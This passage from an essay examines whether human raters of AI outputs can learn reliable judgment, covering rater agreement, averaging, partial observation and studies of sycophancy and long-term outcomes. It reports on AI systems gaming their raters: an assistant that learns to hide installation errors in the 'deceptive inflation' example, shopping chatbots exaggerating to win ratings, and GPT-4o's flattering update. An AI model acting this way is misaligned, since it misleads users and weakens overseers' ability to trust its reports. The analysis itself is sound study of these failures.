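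Low agreement can also lead organisers to change the question. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that at least two experts grade each piece of work, with a third to settle disagreements, and that organisers revise the rubric if agreement is too low. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

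The minimum score for agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.6, which two graders would reach by agreeing 80 per cent of the time when chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. Revising a vague rubric is sensible, but the easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the criteria that are hard to judge, and those may matter most to the user.

### Which tasks a rater could learn

Rating is many different tasks, and they meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

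| Task | Signs of quality in the output | Feedback the rater could get |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Strong for whatever the tests cover | Test results within seconds or minutes |
| Checkable facts | Strong once the rater looks them up | A source or a calculation, if there is time |
| Medical advice | Moderate, and dependent on details about the patient | Other physicians' opinions |
| Business strategy | Weak | Other graders' opinions |
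| Agent work worth a day or more of a person's time | Strong for format and instructions, weaker for buried errors | Other experts' opinions, and faults that appear in use |

A rater who compares two programs can predict which will pass the tests, then run both and find out at once. With enough practice, this should produce skill at spotting faulty code. But the tests cover only what their author thought of, and the rater probably won't find out if the program proves hard to maintain a year later.

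Conditions for learning are almost as favourable when raters check facts. *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks with objective rubric checks, such as whether a computed value falls within a stated range. Human experts agreed with each other on 99.8 per cent of criteria, and an AI grader agreed with them on 96.2 per cent. The comparison included only selected factual, quantitative and structural requirements, so these figures don't measure agreement on professional work in general. A rater with 15 minutes for 500 words may also have to guess at facts that would be easy to check with more time.

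Medical advice is harder to rate. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a response met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in how strict they generally were explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their judgments, and the criterion explained another 15.8 per cent. The unexplained 81.8 per cent includes real differences in how good the responses were, as well as inconsistency.

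Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians fuller cases could therefore prevent some of the disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Even if the physicians all agreed, they would still be relying on what they already knew, because in this procedure they never find out whether a patient got better.

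Business strategy fails both conditions. The result of a strategy may take years to appear and depends on competitors, the economy and luck, so raters have to judge how well the strategy is argued. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience grading at business schools marked answers to business cases. They wrote their own rubrics and often gave the same answer different partial credit. An AI grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with theirs, yet they judged the AI's score to be as good as their own or better in 74 per cent of cases. Experienced graders apparently don't have much faith in their own exact marks. They may be good at recognising a well-argued case analysis, but that is a different skill from recognising a strategy that will work.

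The tasks in GDPval took professionals seven hours on average, and some took weeks, so a grader who spends about an hour comparing the results cannot redo the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. If chance agreement was 50 per cent, that gives a kappa of 0.42, well below *EnterpriseVal*'s minimum. The AI systems lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, except for GPT-5, which lost most often because of formatting errors. An expert can see these faults in the finished document, but a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet may not show until someone acts on it.

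Agreement among AI judges does not solve this problem. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges gave the same verdict on GDPval work 72 to 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the human experts did. The higher agreement may mean that the AI judges are more accurate, or only that they respond to the same surface features.

### Expertise from another job

If raters of medical advice or strategy learn little from rating, most of their skill has to come from elsewhere, which is why developers recruit physicians and bankers. Much of what a physician knows will transfer to rating, because a dose that would harm a patient is just as dangerous when it appears in an AI's answer.

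A physician's quick impression of whether an author is competent may transfer less well to AI outputs. Years of reading colleagues' letters may have taught the physician that a precise, well-organised letter usually comes from someone who understands the case. This is a reasonable cue with human authors, because it is hard to write well about medicine without knowing any. But a language model can write fluently about almost anything, and training it towards raters' approval gives its answers the features raters like, even when they are wrong.

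Suppose that half of all answers are sound, and that 80 per cent of sound answers but only 20 per cent of unsound ones are fluent. A fluent answer then has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If, after training, 95 per cent of sound answers and 90 per cent of unsound ones are fluent, a fluent answer has only a 51 per cent chance of being sound. The physician's intuition hasn't changed, but the physician learned it in one setting and now applies it in another, where fluency is almost useless as a cue. Similarly, a financial ratio becomes a less useful cue when every investor starts buying on it.

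*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites work by Wen and colleagues in which trained models led people with limited time or competence to think that answers and programs were better than they were. Those people were not physicians judging medical advice, so we can't tell from this how much a physician's intuition would suffer.

AI systems also have unusual patterns of ability. A person who can solve advanced physics problems can usually plan a train journey too, but Dzieza reports that a model may solve the physics and then recommend changing between lines that don't connect. Raters who check less carefully after seeing a model solve a hard problem may miss mistakes on easier tasks, because they are relying on a cue that works for people.

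Raters can learn some of a model's weaknesses on the job. Companies pay some raters to write "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail. A rater who knows the right answer gets quick, clear feedback about where the model is weak. But a new version may fail in different places, so what the rater learned may no longer apply.

### Averaging many raters

A developer can also collect more ratings and average them. This works well for some errors. Suppose each rating contains an error that all the raters share, with standard deviation b across answers, and a separate individual error with standard deviation s. If these errors are independent, then with n raters:

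error variance of the average = b² + s²/n

On a 10-point scale, let b be 1 and s be 2. The typical error in the table is the square root of the error variance.

| Number of raters | Error variance | Typical error | Typical error if there were no shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.53 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

The first few extra raters reduce the error a lot. After about ten, most of the remaining error is shared by all the raters, and even a million raters would not bring the typical error below 1. A large panel could also seem more accurate than it is, because its average would hardly change if the developer hired another panel of the same kind.

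In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random, or deliberately choosing the worst, but wondered how much it mattered when hundreds of others were rating too. If the others are careful, one person's bad ratings probably don't matter much. An error shared by hundreds of conscientious raters, such as mistaking fluency for knowledge, would do more damage.

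AI graders can share errors as well. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven of them with teaching assistants who had marked student projects out of 100. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points. Averaging the seven AI graders' marks would still leave them about 28 points below the teaching assistants' marks. This doesn't prove the AI graders were wrong, since the teaching assistants may have been too generous, but it shows that adding more graders of the same type doesn't necessarily bring the average closer to a human standard.

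If raters were equally harsh on every answer, it would do no harm in RLHF, because both answers' scores would fall by the same amount and the comparison would not change. Shared errors matter there only when they favour one type of answer over another.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who all see the same incomplete evidence are bound to share some errors. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so people rewarded the wrong behaviour. More viewers would not have helped, because they would all have seen the hand from the same angle.

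Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about this problem. They call an AI system's way of choosing actions a policy. Raters see only part of what a policy does, form a belief about the rest and compare outputs on that basis. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the raters. For any policy, on average:

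apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best. It looks better than the truly best policy but is worth less, so the equation implies that raters overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up some real value to make a good impression.

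Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but raters score it 8, while another is worth 7 but raters score it 9. RLHF will favour the second policy because raters overestimate it by 2 and underestimate the best one by 2.

In one example, an assistant tries to install software and fails, and the rater sees only a log. If the log shows the error, the rater values the result at −4. If the assistant uses a command that hides error messages, the rater sees only an earlier success and values the result at +1, so the assistant learns from training to hide errors.

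More suspicious raters would not necessarily solve the problem. In another example, the software prints nothing when it installs correctly. A suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read.

If developers knew exactly what raters believed when they saw each log, they could take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, the raters' choices were consistent with more than one set of aims, and more comparisons of the same kind could not have shown which set was right.

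The proof covers an idealised case with unlimited data, raters who choose according to a simple formula, and observations that depend in a fixed way on what happened. It doesn't establish how much value is lost, and it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best really is best. But it shows that the remedy is to give raters better evidence, not simply to collect more ratings. Developers could combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones by people who inspect everything the system did.

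### Reasons not to call all rating wicked

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, which raters don't have to rely on. A rater can run a program, recalculate a total or look up a drug in a reference book. GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison and wrote detailed justifications. A rubric also makes a rater consider the same points every time, and much of the benefit of structured tools for predicting violence seems to come from this consistency.

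Judging may also be easier than producing. Lambert argues that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is clearly true of some tasks. It could take someone hours to find the two primes whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is correct. It's less true of a strategy paper that depends on a forecast of demand, because a rater has to wait to find out whether the forecast was right. Comparisons may also become harder as models improve. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses but were divided on borderline ones, and strong models give few clearly bad responses.

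Rating medical advice or strategy is still a wicked learning environment by the definition used here, because raters don't find out whether the advice or strategy worked. This limits what they can learn from the work, but they can still rely on what they knew before they started. A physician, for example, can recognise a dangerous dose without being told what happened to the patient.

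## Ratings of AI outputs compared with later outcomes

People who rate advice rarely find out whether it worked. Researchers can test this by recording people's ratings of an answer when they read it and comparing those ratings with the results after they act on it. Such studies now cover shopping, personal problems, quarrels and scientific research, over periods from a few minutes to about three months.

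In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, RLHF raised evaluators' approval without making more answers correct. The correct answers already existed when the evaluators gave their ratings, so a more careful evaluator could in principle have found them. Advice is harder to rate because its value depends on what happens next, which the rater has to predict.

### A shopping assistant rated twice

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shopping task to measure how far such predictions go wrong. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution at the lowest possible price. The shop offers three televisions, and only its chatbot can see all their features. The customer questions the chatbot, buys one television or none, and rates the service from 1 to 5.

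The researchers score the purchase separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable television:

value = lowest price of any suitable television ÷ price paid

A customer who pays $1,860 when another 8K television costs $1,438 therefore gets a value of 0.77.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for this task in two ways. In the first, a rater compared two conversations knowing only what the chatbots had said. In the second, the rater also learned whether the chosen item had the required feature. They call the second method hindsight simulation, because a language model simulates the purchase and its result before the rater judges. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, so a chatbot can earn a better one by exaggerating. Exaggerating helps much less once the rater knows the television's actual resolution.

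The training ratings came from a larger language model rather than from people. The model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared the chatbots, producing 10,000 comparisons. To check its ratings, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same chatbot as the model in all ten. This is encouraging, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

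When chatbots were trained with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average value of −0.71. The same starting model, trained with simulated outcomes, ended with satisfaction of 0.41 and a value of 0.18. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the first chatbot, even though it led to worse purchases. The researchers found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

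They then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
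| Rating after outcomes were revealed | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, although one chatbot was much worse for its customers. Among people who used the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, which was fairly honest, higher first ratings went with better purchases. The other chatbot had been rewarded in training for pleasing customers, and Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among its users. Both groups came from the same pool of participants and did the same task, so the difference probably lies in the chatbots.

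The test took about five minutes, and participants were not spending their own money. More importantly, the designers knew every outcome, because a table listed each product's features. No such table exists for a career change or a business strategy, so a language model would have to guess how either one turned out.

Liang and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so misleading people doesn't earn the chatbot better ratings. When they replaced the large simulator with the small model they were training, average value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Their argument answers the problem of flattery well, but the simulator's own errors can still distort the ratings. If it wrongly predicts that a strategy works, raters will reward every chatbot that recommends it.

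Hindsight can also leave out the options the customer did not choose. In one example, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer wanted, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The outcome would have looked fine because the dishwasher had adjustable racks. Like a hiring manager who never hears how rejected applicants would have performed, the customer could not learn of the better choice. The researchers also tried showing the rater the facts about every item, which is possible in a simulation but rarely in practice.

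### The GPT-4o update

A much larger test of immediate approval happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users or flatter them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

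Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, finishing on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to give testers' impressions more weight.

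This looks like a success for expert intuition. The testers had spent a lot of time with earlier models, and they sensed a problem that had not shown up in the measurements, much as the fire officer sensed something wrong in the burning house. But they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

We also need to know how often an update felt wrong to testers and turned out to be fine, but OpenAI doesn't give a count. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about three of the five for reasons unrelated to the updates' quality, there would still have been a 60 per cent chance that the one bad update was among those three. People would probably have forgotten this warning if the release hadn't failed.

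The episode is therefore good evidence that users can approve of a model with a serious fault, but weak evidence that testers can reliably spot one. They may be able to learn to, since faults in a widely used model can appear within days of its release. However, major updates are infrequent, and a company that held back every update its testers disliked would never discover which were harmless. OpenAI could learn more by asking testers before each release to estimate the probability of a serious problem, and scoring their estimates afterwards.

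### Approval of flattering advice

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may be a poor judge of the answer, because they have a stake in who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 leading AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature.

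Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour.

| Effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Own conflict |
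|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

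Stanford (2026) reports that participants found sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs equally objective. They may have missed the flattery because the sycophantic AIs seldom told users outright that they were right, and tended to put their support in neutral, academic language. A rater who takes a balanced tone as a sign of a balanced opinion would be easy to mislead.

Cheng and colleagues recorded what people believed and intended straight after reading the advice, but did not follow them to see whether they apologised or whether the relationship recovered. The imagined disputes came with an independent verdict that the person had behaved badly, but for the real conflicts the researchers had only the participant's account. Some of those participants may well have been in the right, in which case becoming more certain would not be a mistake.

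The comparison was also between endorsement and criticism, so the critical replies may have caused part of the gap. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI that gave several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame differs from unwillingness to apologise, so the two results can both be right, but they leave it unclear how much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from flattery.

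Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised the separate question of whether AI is unusually sycophantic in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that people "are also likely to behave sycophantically" and that online comments may not represent ordinary social life. A poster's friends might have taken the poster's side too. Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had chosen people with no stake in the poster's dispute because users often see AI as a neutral source, and their results also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers.

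Meng's objection to the claim that AI flatters people more than other people do is fair, but it matters less for ratings, because participants in the experiments preferred the sycophantic replies whatever their friends would have said. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be harder to use. If so, a developer that removed the flattery could expect lower ratings even if the advice improved.

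### Follow-ups after days and weeks

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People given the sycophantic AI consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs, and they felt better after talking to it. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who had used the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

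This is direct evidence that ratings and a later outcome can move in opposite directions, though the difference in satisfaction was small. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56 per cent of the time. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people and did not differ in intellectual humility. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm, so the result may not apply to advice in general.

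Other same-day measures can make advice look worse than it turns out to be. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no lower or higher than the control group's, though about 75 per cent of them said they had followed the advice.

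Luettgau and colleagues also tested which of the first day's ratings predicted whether people would follow the advice. A stated intention to follow it was a strong predictor, and people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Because the analysis considered all the ratings together, believing the advice was valuable may still have mattered by strengthening the intention to follow it. People could predict their own behaviour to some extent, but following advice is not the same as benefiting from it. Those who followed the advice reported greater gains in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act and to improve.

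Ratings and outcomes can also agree. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, reports a sustained reduction in distress after one session. When asked that day whether they would recommend the chatbot, users gave it an average of 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 for a control group that only answered survey questions. Seven days later, 56 per cent of the chatbot's users who responded reported a sudden insight, compared with 23 per cent of the control group. The treatment that helped more was therefore also rated higher, but comparing a chatbot with a survey is an easy test. It doesn't show whether ratings could be used to identify the better of two chatbots, or whether the users who gave the highest ratings recovered best.

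Evidence from everyday use is less controlled but covers many more people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, replace users' values with the AI's or lead users to act against their own values. The most common type of severe case, in which users might form false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

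Some conversations continued long enough to show what users did next. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, and often regretted it at once. "It wasn't me," some said. Ratings were lower where users had acted and expressed regret, which resembles the fall in Liang and colleagues' second ratings. In another group of about 50, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs. Some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result, but most of the group still held the beliefs. A second rating from these users would probably not have corrected the first, because they had seen the consequences without recognising the mistake.

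### Research ideas before and after the work

Of these studies, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) has the longest time between rating and result. In an earlier experiment, experts had scored a language model's research proposals higher than proposals by other experts. For the 2025 study, 43 researchers carried out the proposals. Each was randomly assigned a human or AI idea, had three months to finish, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

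| Average score (1 to 10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 |

At first, the experts were about right on average about how well the human ideas would work, but they greatly overestimated the AI ideas. We would expect this if they relied on cues learned from human proposals, like the physician who takes fluent writing as a sign of knowledge.

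Even for human ideas, which experts rated accurately on average, the ratings did not reliably distinguish good ideas from bad ones. Si and colleagues report that scores from before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases. The AI proposals that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out.

After the projects were finished, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the size of the fall may not apply to current systems. The final scores were also expert opinions. They were based on experimental results, which makes them better evidence than opinions of a proposal, but they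 do not show whether anyone later found the research useful.

### Outcomes that take years

None of these studies tests whether a rating predicts how someone will be doing years later. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which its authors call longitudinal, 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on just five consecutive days. Their views of how competent and useful the AI was changed more because of repeated use than because of whether it had personal information about them. Opinions of an adviser can therefore change within a week, before most relationship advice has had time to work or fail.

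A theoretical result in Liang and colleagues' paper helps to show how much a short follow-up could miss. Suppose each month's consequences count for γ times as much as the previous month's, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the advice could make an equally large difference in any month, then after n months:

largest share of the possible difference still to come = γⁿ

With γ at 0.9, a rater who waits a year could still miss up to 28 per cent of the possible difference. With γ at 0.99, which gives much more weight to the distant future, the rater could miss up to 89 per cent after a year and 99 per cent after a month. These are upper limits, and the first month may be a good guide to the rest, depending on the advice. A customer knows almost at once if a television has the wrong resolution, but someone who leaves a secure job may be happy for a year and regret it after five.

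Researchers could start a longer test now by storing ratings and comparing them with outcomes years later, as Tetlock did with forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The models would be out of date by then, but researchers would still learn whether people can recognise advice that works in the long run. The test would need to be large, because many other things affect people's lives over several years. If ratings correlated at 0.1 with later well-being, a study would need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 3,100.

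Recruiting that many people is feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues had over 2,300 participants. Interpreting the results would be harder. People who think highly of advice may put more effort into following it, and that effort could make the advice succeed. This is the same treatment effect that misled the waiter about his customers' tips. To separate the effect of the advice's quality from that of effort, researchers would have to randomly assign different advice to people with similar problems, have independent raters score it, and keep in touch with everyone for years, including those who ignored it.

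## Rating answers to questions of value

Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether she should move her frail mother into a care home. Her mother has fallen twice but wants to stay in her own house. Researchers could follow many such families for years and record how often the mothers fell, how long they lived and how content they were. The records would not show how much a mother's safety should count against her wish to stay at home. The question is value-laden because its answer depends on what is good or fair as well as on facts.

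### Preference, approval and rightness

A developer who shows a rater two answers to this woman and asks which is "better" could mean several things.

| What the rater has to judge | What could correct the rater |
|---|---|
| Preference: which answer do you like more? | Little except the rater's own second thoughts |
| Approval: which answer would a certain group, or a written policy, approve of? | A survey of the group, or the policy's authors |
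| Rightness: which answer gives the advice she ought to follow? | No agreed outcome |

A rater who prefers the gentler of two answers is largely the authority on that preference. But the rater may choose differently after rereading the answers, or may like one because it flatters the user. The woman or her mother may also want something other than what the rater prefers.

Approval is easier to check. Suppose a rater predicts that 70 per cent of people who have cared for a parent would approve of an answer that advises the move, and a survey finds that 45 per cent do. The rater now knows the size and direction of the error. After a few hundred predictions, an attentive rater should get better at judging what carers approve of. Raters can get similar feedback on whether an answer follows a written policy. If the policy requires the AI to set out the options and leave the choice to the user,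 the people who wrote it can say whether an answer that recommends the care home breaks the rule.

But people can become skilled at applying a bad standard. *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, by the philosopher Theodore Bach, describes a hypothetical quack doctor who gives pupils clear and immediate feedback on how to apply snake oil. The pupils become very good at following the rules, even though the treatment doesn't cure anyone.

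Ratings don't show which of these questions a rater had in mind. Lambert lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open problem. If some raters of the care home answers apply the policy while others say what they would do with their own mothers, the reward model will combine both kinds of judgment in a single score.

### The forecasts inside a value question

Much of the care home question is about facts. Suppose moving would cut the mother's chance of a serious fall over the next year from 30 to 15 per cent, but also cut her chance of being content from 80 to 40 per cent. Considering only these two effects, the move would be worthwhile only if avoiding a serious fall mattered more than about 2.7 times (40 ÷ 15) as much as a year of contentment.

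Researchers can check those percentages, although they would have to allow for the possibility that families who choose a care home have frailer parents. If the move reduced the risk of a fall by only 5 points, the figure of 2.7 would rise to 8, and many people who had favoured the move might oppose it without any change in their values. A nurse who has looked after hundreds of old people may therefore judge much of the answer better than a philosopher. But no follow-up study could show whether 2.7 is too much weight to give to a fall.

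To avoid the problem, an AI system could give the forecasts and let the family weigh them. Raters could check most of that answer. However, leaving the choice to the family is itself a value judgment, and some people would want the AI to speak up for the mother.

### Whether philosophers get the right training

Moral philosophers spend their careers on questions of right and wrong, so a developer might hire them as raters, as it hires physicians for medical questions. Philosophers disagree about whether their training gives them better intuitions. The dispute began when experiments suggested that people's judgments about thought experiments changed with irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases. Most participants had no training in philosophy, and some philosophers replied that trained judges would do better, an argument known as the expertise defence.

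Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, examined the defence in light of research on expertise. They considered whether philosophers might benefit from better concepts, mastery of established theories or practice with hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to believe that any of these protects philosophers from the errors other people make.

In 2013 Jesper Ryberg made the related argument that moral philosophers may judge hundreds of cases but can't learn from them, because they have no record of which judgments were correct. Chess players, by contrast, find out who won, and mathematicians can check a proof.

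Bach explains how this problem differs from those of other professions. A parole board may never hear what happened to a prisoner it released, but its members know that a new violent crime would mean they had made a mistake. Moral philosophers often disagree about what would count as a mistake, and even if they all agreed, they could be wrong. A chess player who thought being checkmated meant winning would not improve, however many games they played.

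Bach nevertheless defends philosophical expertise in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*. Bach points out that the research on feedback mostly concerns people who predict events, intervene in them or sort things into fixed categories. Philosophers more often try to build general theories. They can check by reasoning alone whether a theory is consistent and simple, and how much it explains.

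Suppose a philosopher proposes that children should always respect a competent parent's wishes about where to live. A colleague describes a mother who can stay at home only if her daughter gives up work to look after her. The philosopher must either accept that the daughter should give up her job or revise the rule. The colleague's example is a kind of prompt feedback. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, James Andow (2015) argues that philosophers do receive enough feedback about their intuitions.

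Training like this could well make someone better at seeing what a principle implies and noticing when two judgments conflict. But if one person consistently put safety first and another independence, a test of consistency could not show which of them was right. Bach's defence is also mainly about theories, and Bach concedes that the argument from missing feedback may be strongest in applied ethics, which includes the care home question.

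In *Why Don't Philosophers Do Their Intuition Practice?*, Andow (2018) raises another difficulty. If philosophical training makes intuitions more reliable, more practice should improve them further, yet philosophers are reluctant to practise.

### Learning morality from other people

Moral intuition might instead come from ordinary social life. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), Peter Railton argues that moral feelings come from a flexible learning system, rather than being fast, automatic reflexes. This system uses experience to update a person's sense of what is worth doing. One of his examples is a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, drops her usual detached style and wins the case by speaking from the heart. Her success shows social skill, but she learns from the verdict only that she persuaded the jury, not whether her client deserved to go free.

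In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Joshua Greene (2017) accepts that moral intuitions can come from sophisticated learning but sets two requirements for trusting them. The learner needs a representative set of cases, and the feedback has to match the values the learner is supposed to acquire. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba. An instructor also has to know which fish are worth catching, and that depends on whether the aim is to eat them, sell them or enjoy the struggle.

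The feedback requirement is hard to meet when communities disagree. One woman's relatives may think it shameful to put a parent in a home, while another's may think it irresponsible not to. If their relatives tell them so as soon as they mention the idea, both women get quick, clear and consistent feedback but learn opposite lessons. Greene therefore trusts moral intuition more for everyday cooperation within a group than for disputes between groups.

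Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, gives a partial answer by listing standards that rival moral theories share, including impartiality, consistency, independence from special authority and concern for harm and benefit. A relative who objects to the care home only because of what the neighbours might say would not meet them. These standards can rule out some bad lessons, but two people could meet all of them and still disagree about the mother.

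Railton and Greene also interpret the trolley problem differently. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. People in many cultures think it worse to save them by pushing a man in front of the trolley than by switching it to a track where it will kill someone else. Bioethics Today's *In Defense of Intuition* reports that Railton also asked about trust, which stayed about the same for someone who would flip the switch but fell for someone who would push the man. The intuition may thus reflect a sensible lesson about what sort of person would push. Greene replies that such intuitions can "give the right answers to the wrong questions". Pushing people in front of vehicles almost never saves lives, so experience teaches us to recoil from it, but in this puzzle it would save five. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* likewise argues that a sophisticated learning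 process is not enough to make an intuition trustworthy, and that philosophers who rely on one should give reasons to trust it.

### Tests of philosophers' intuitions

If the expertise defence is right, irrelevant details should affect philosophers' judgments less than other people's. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

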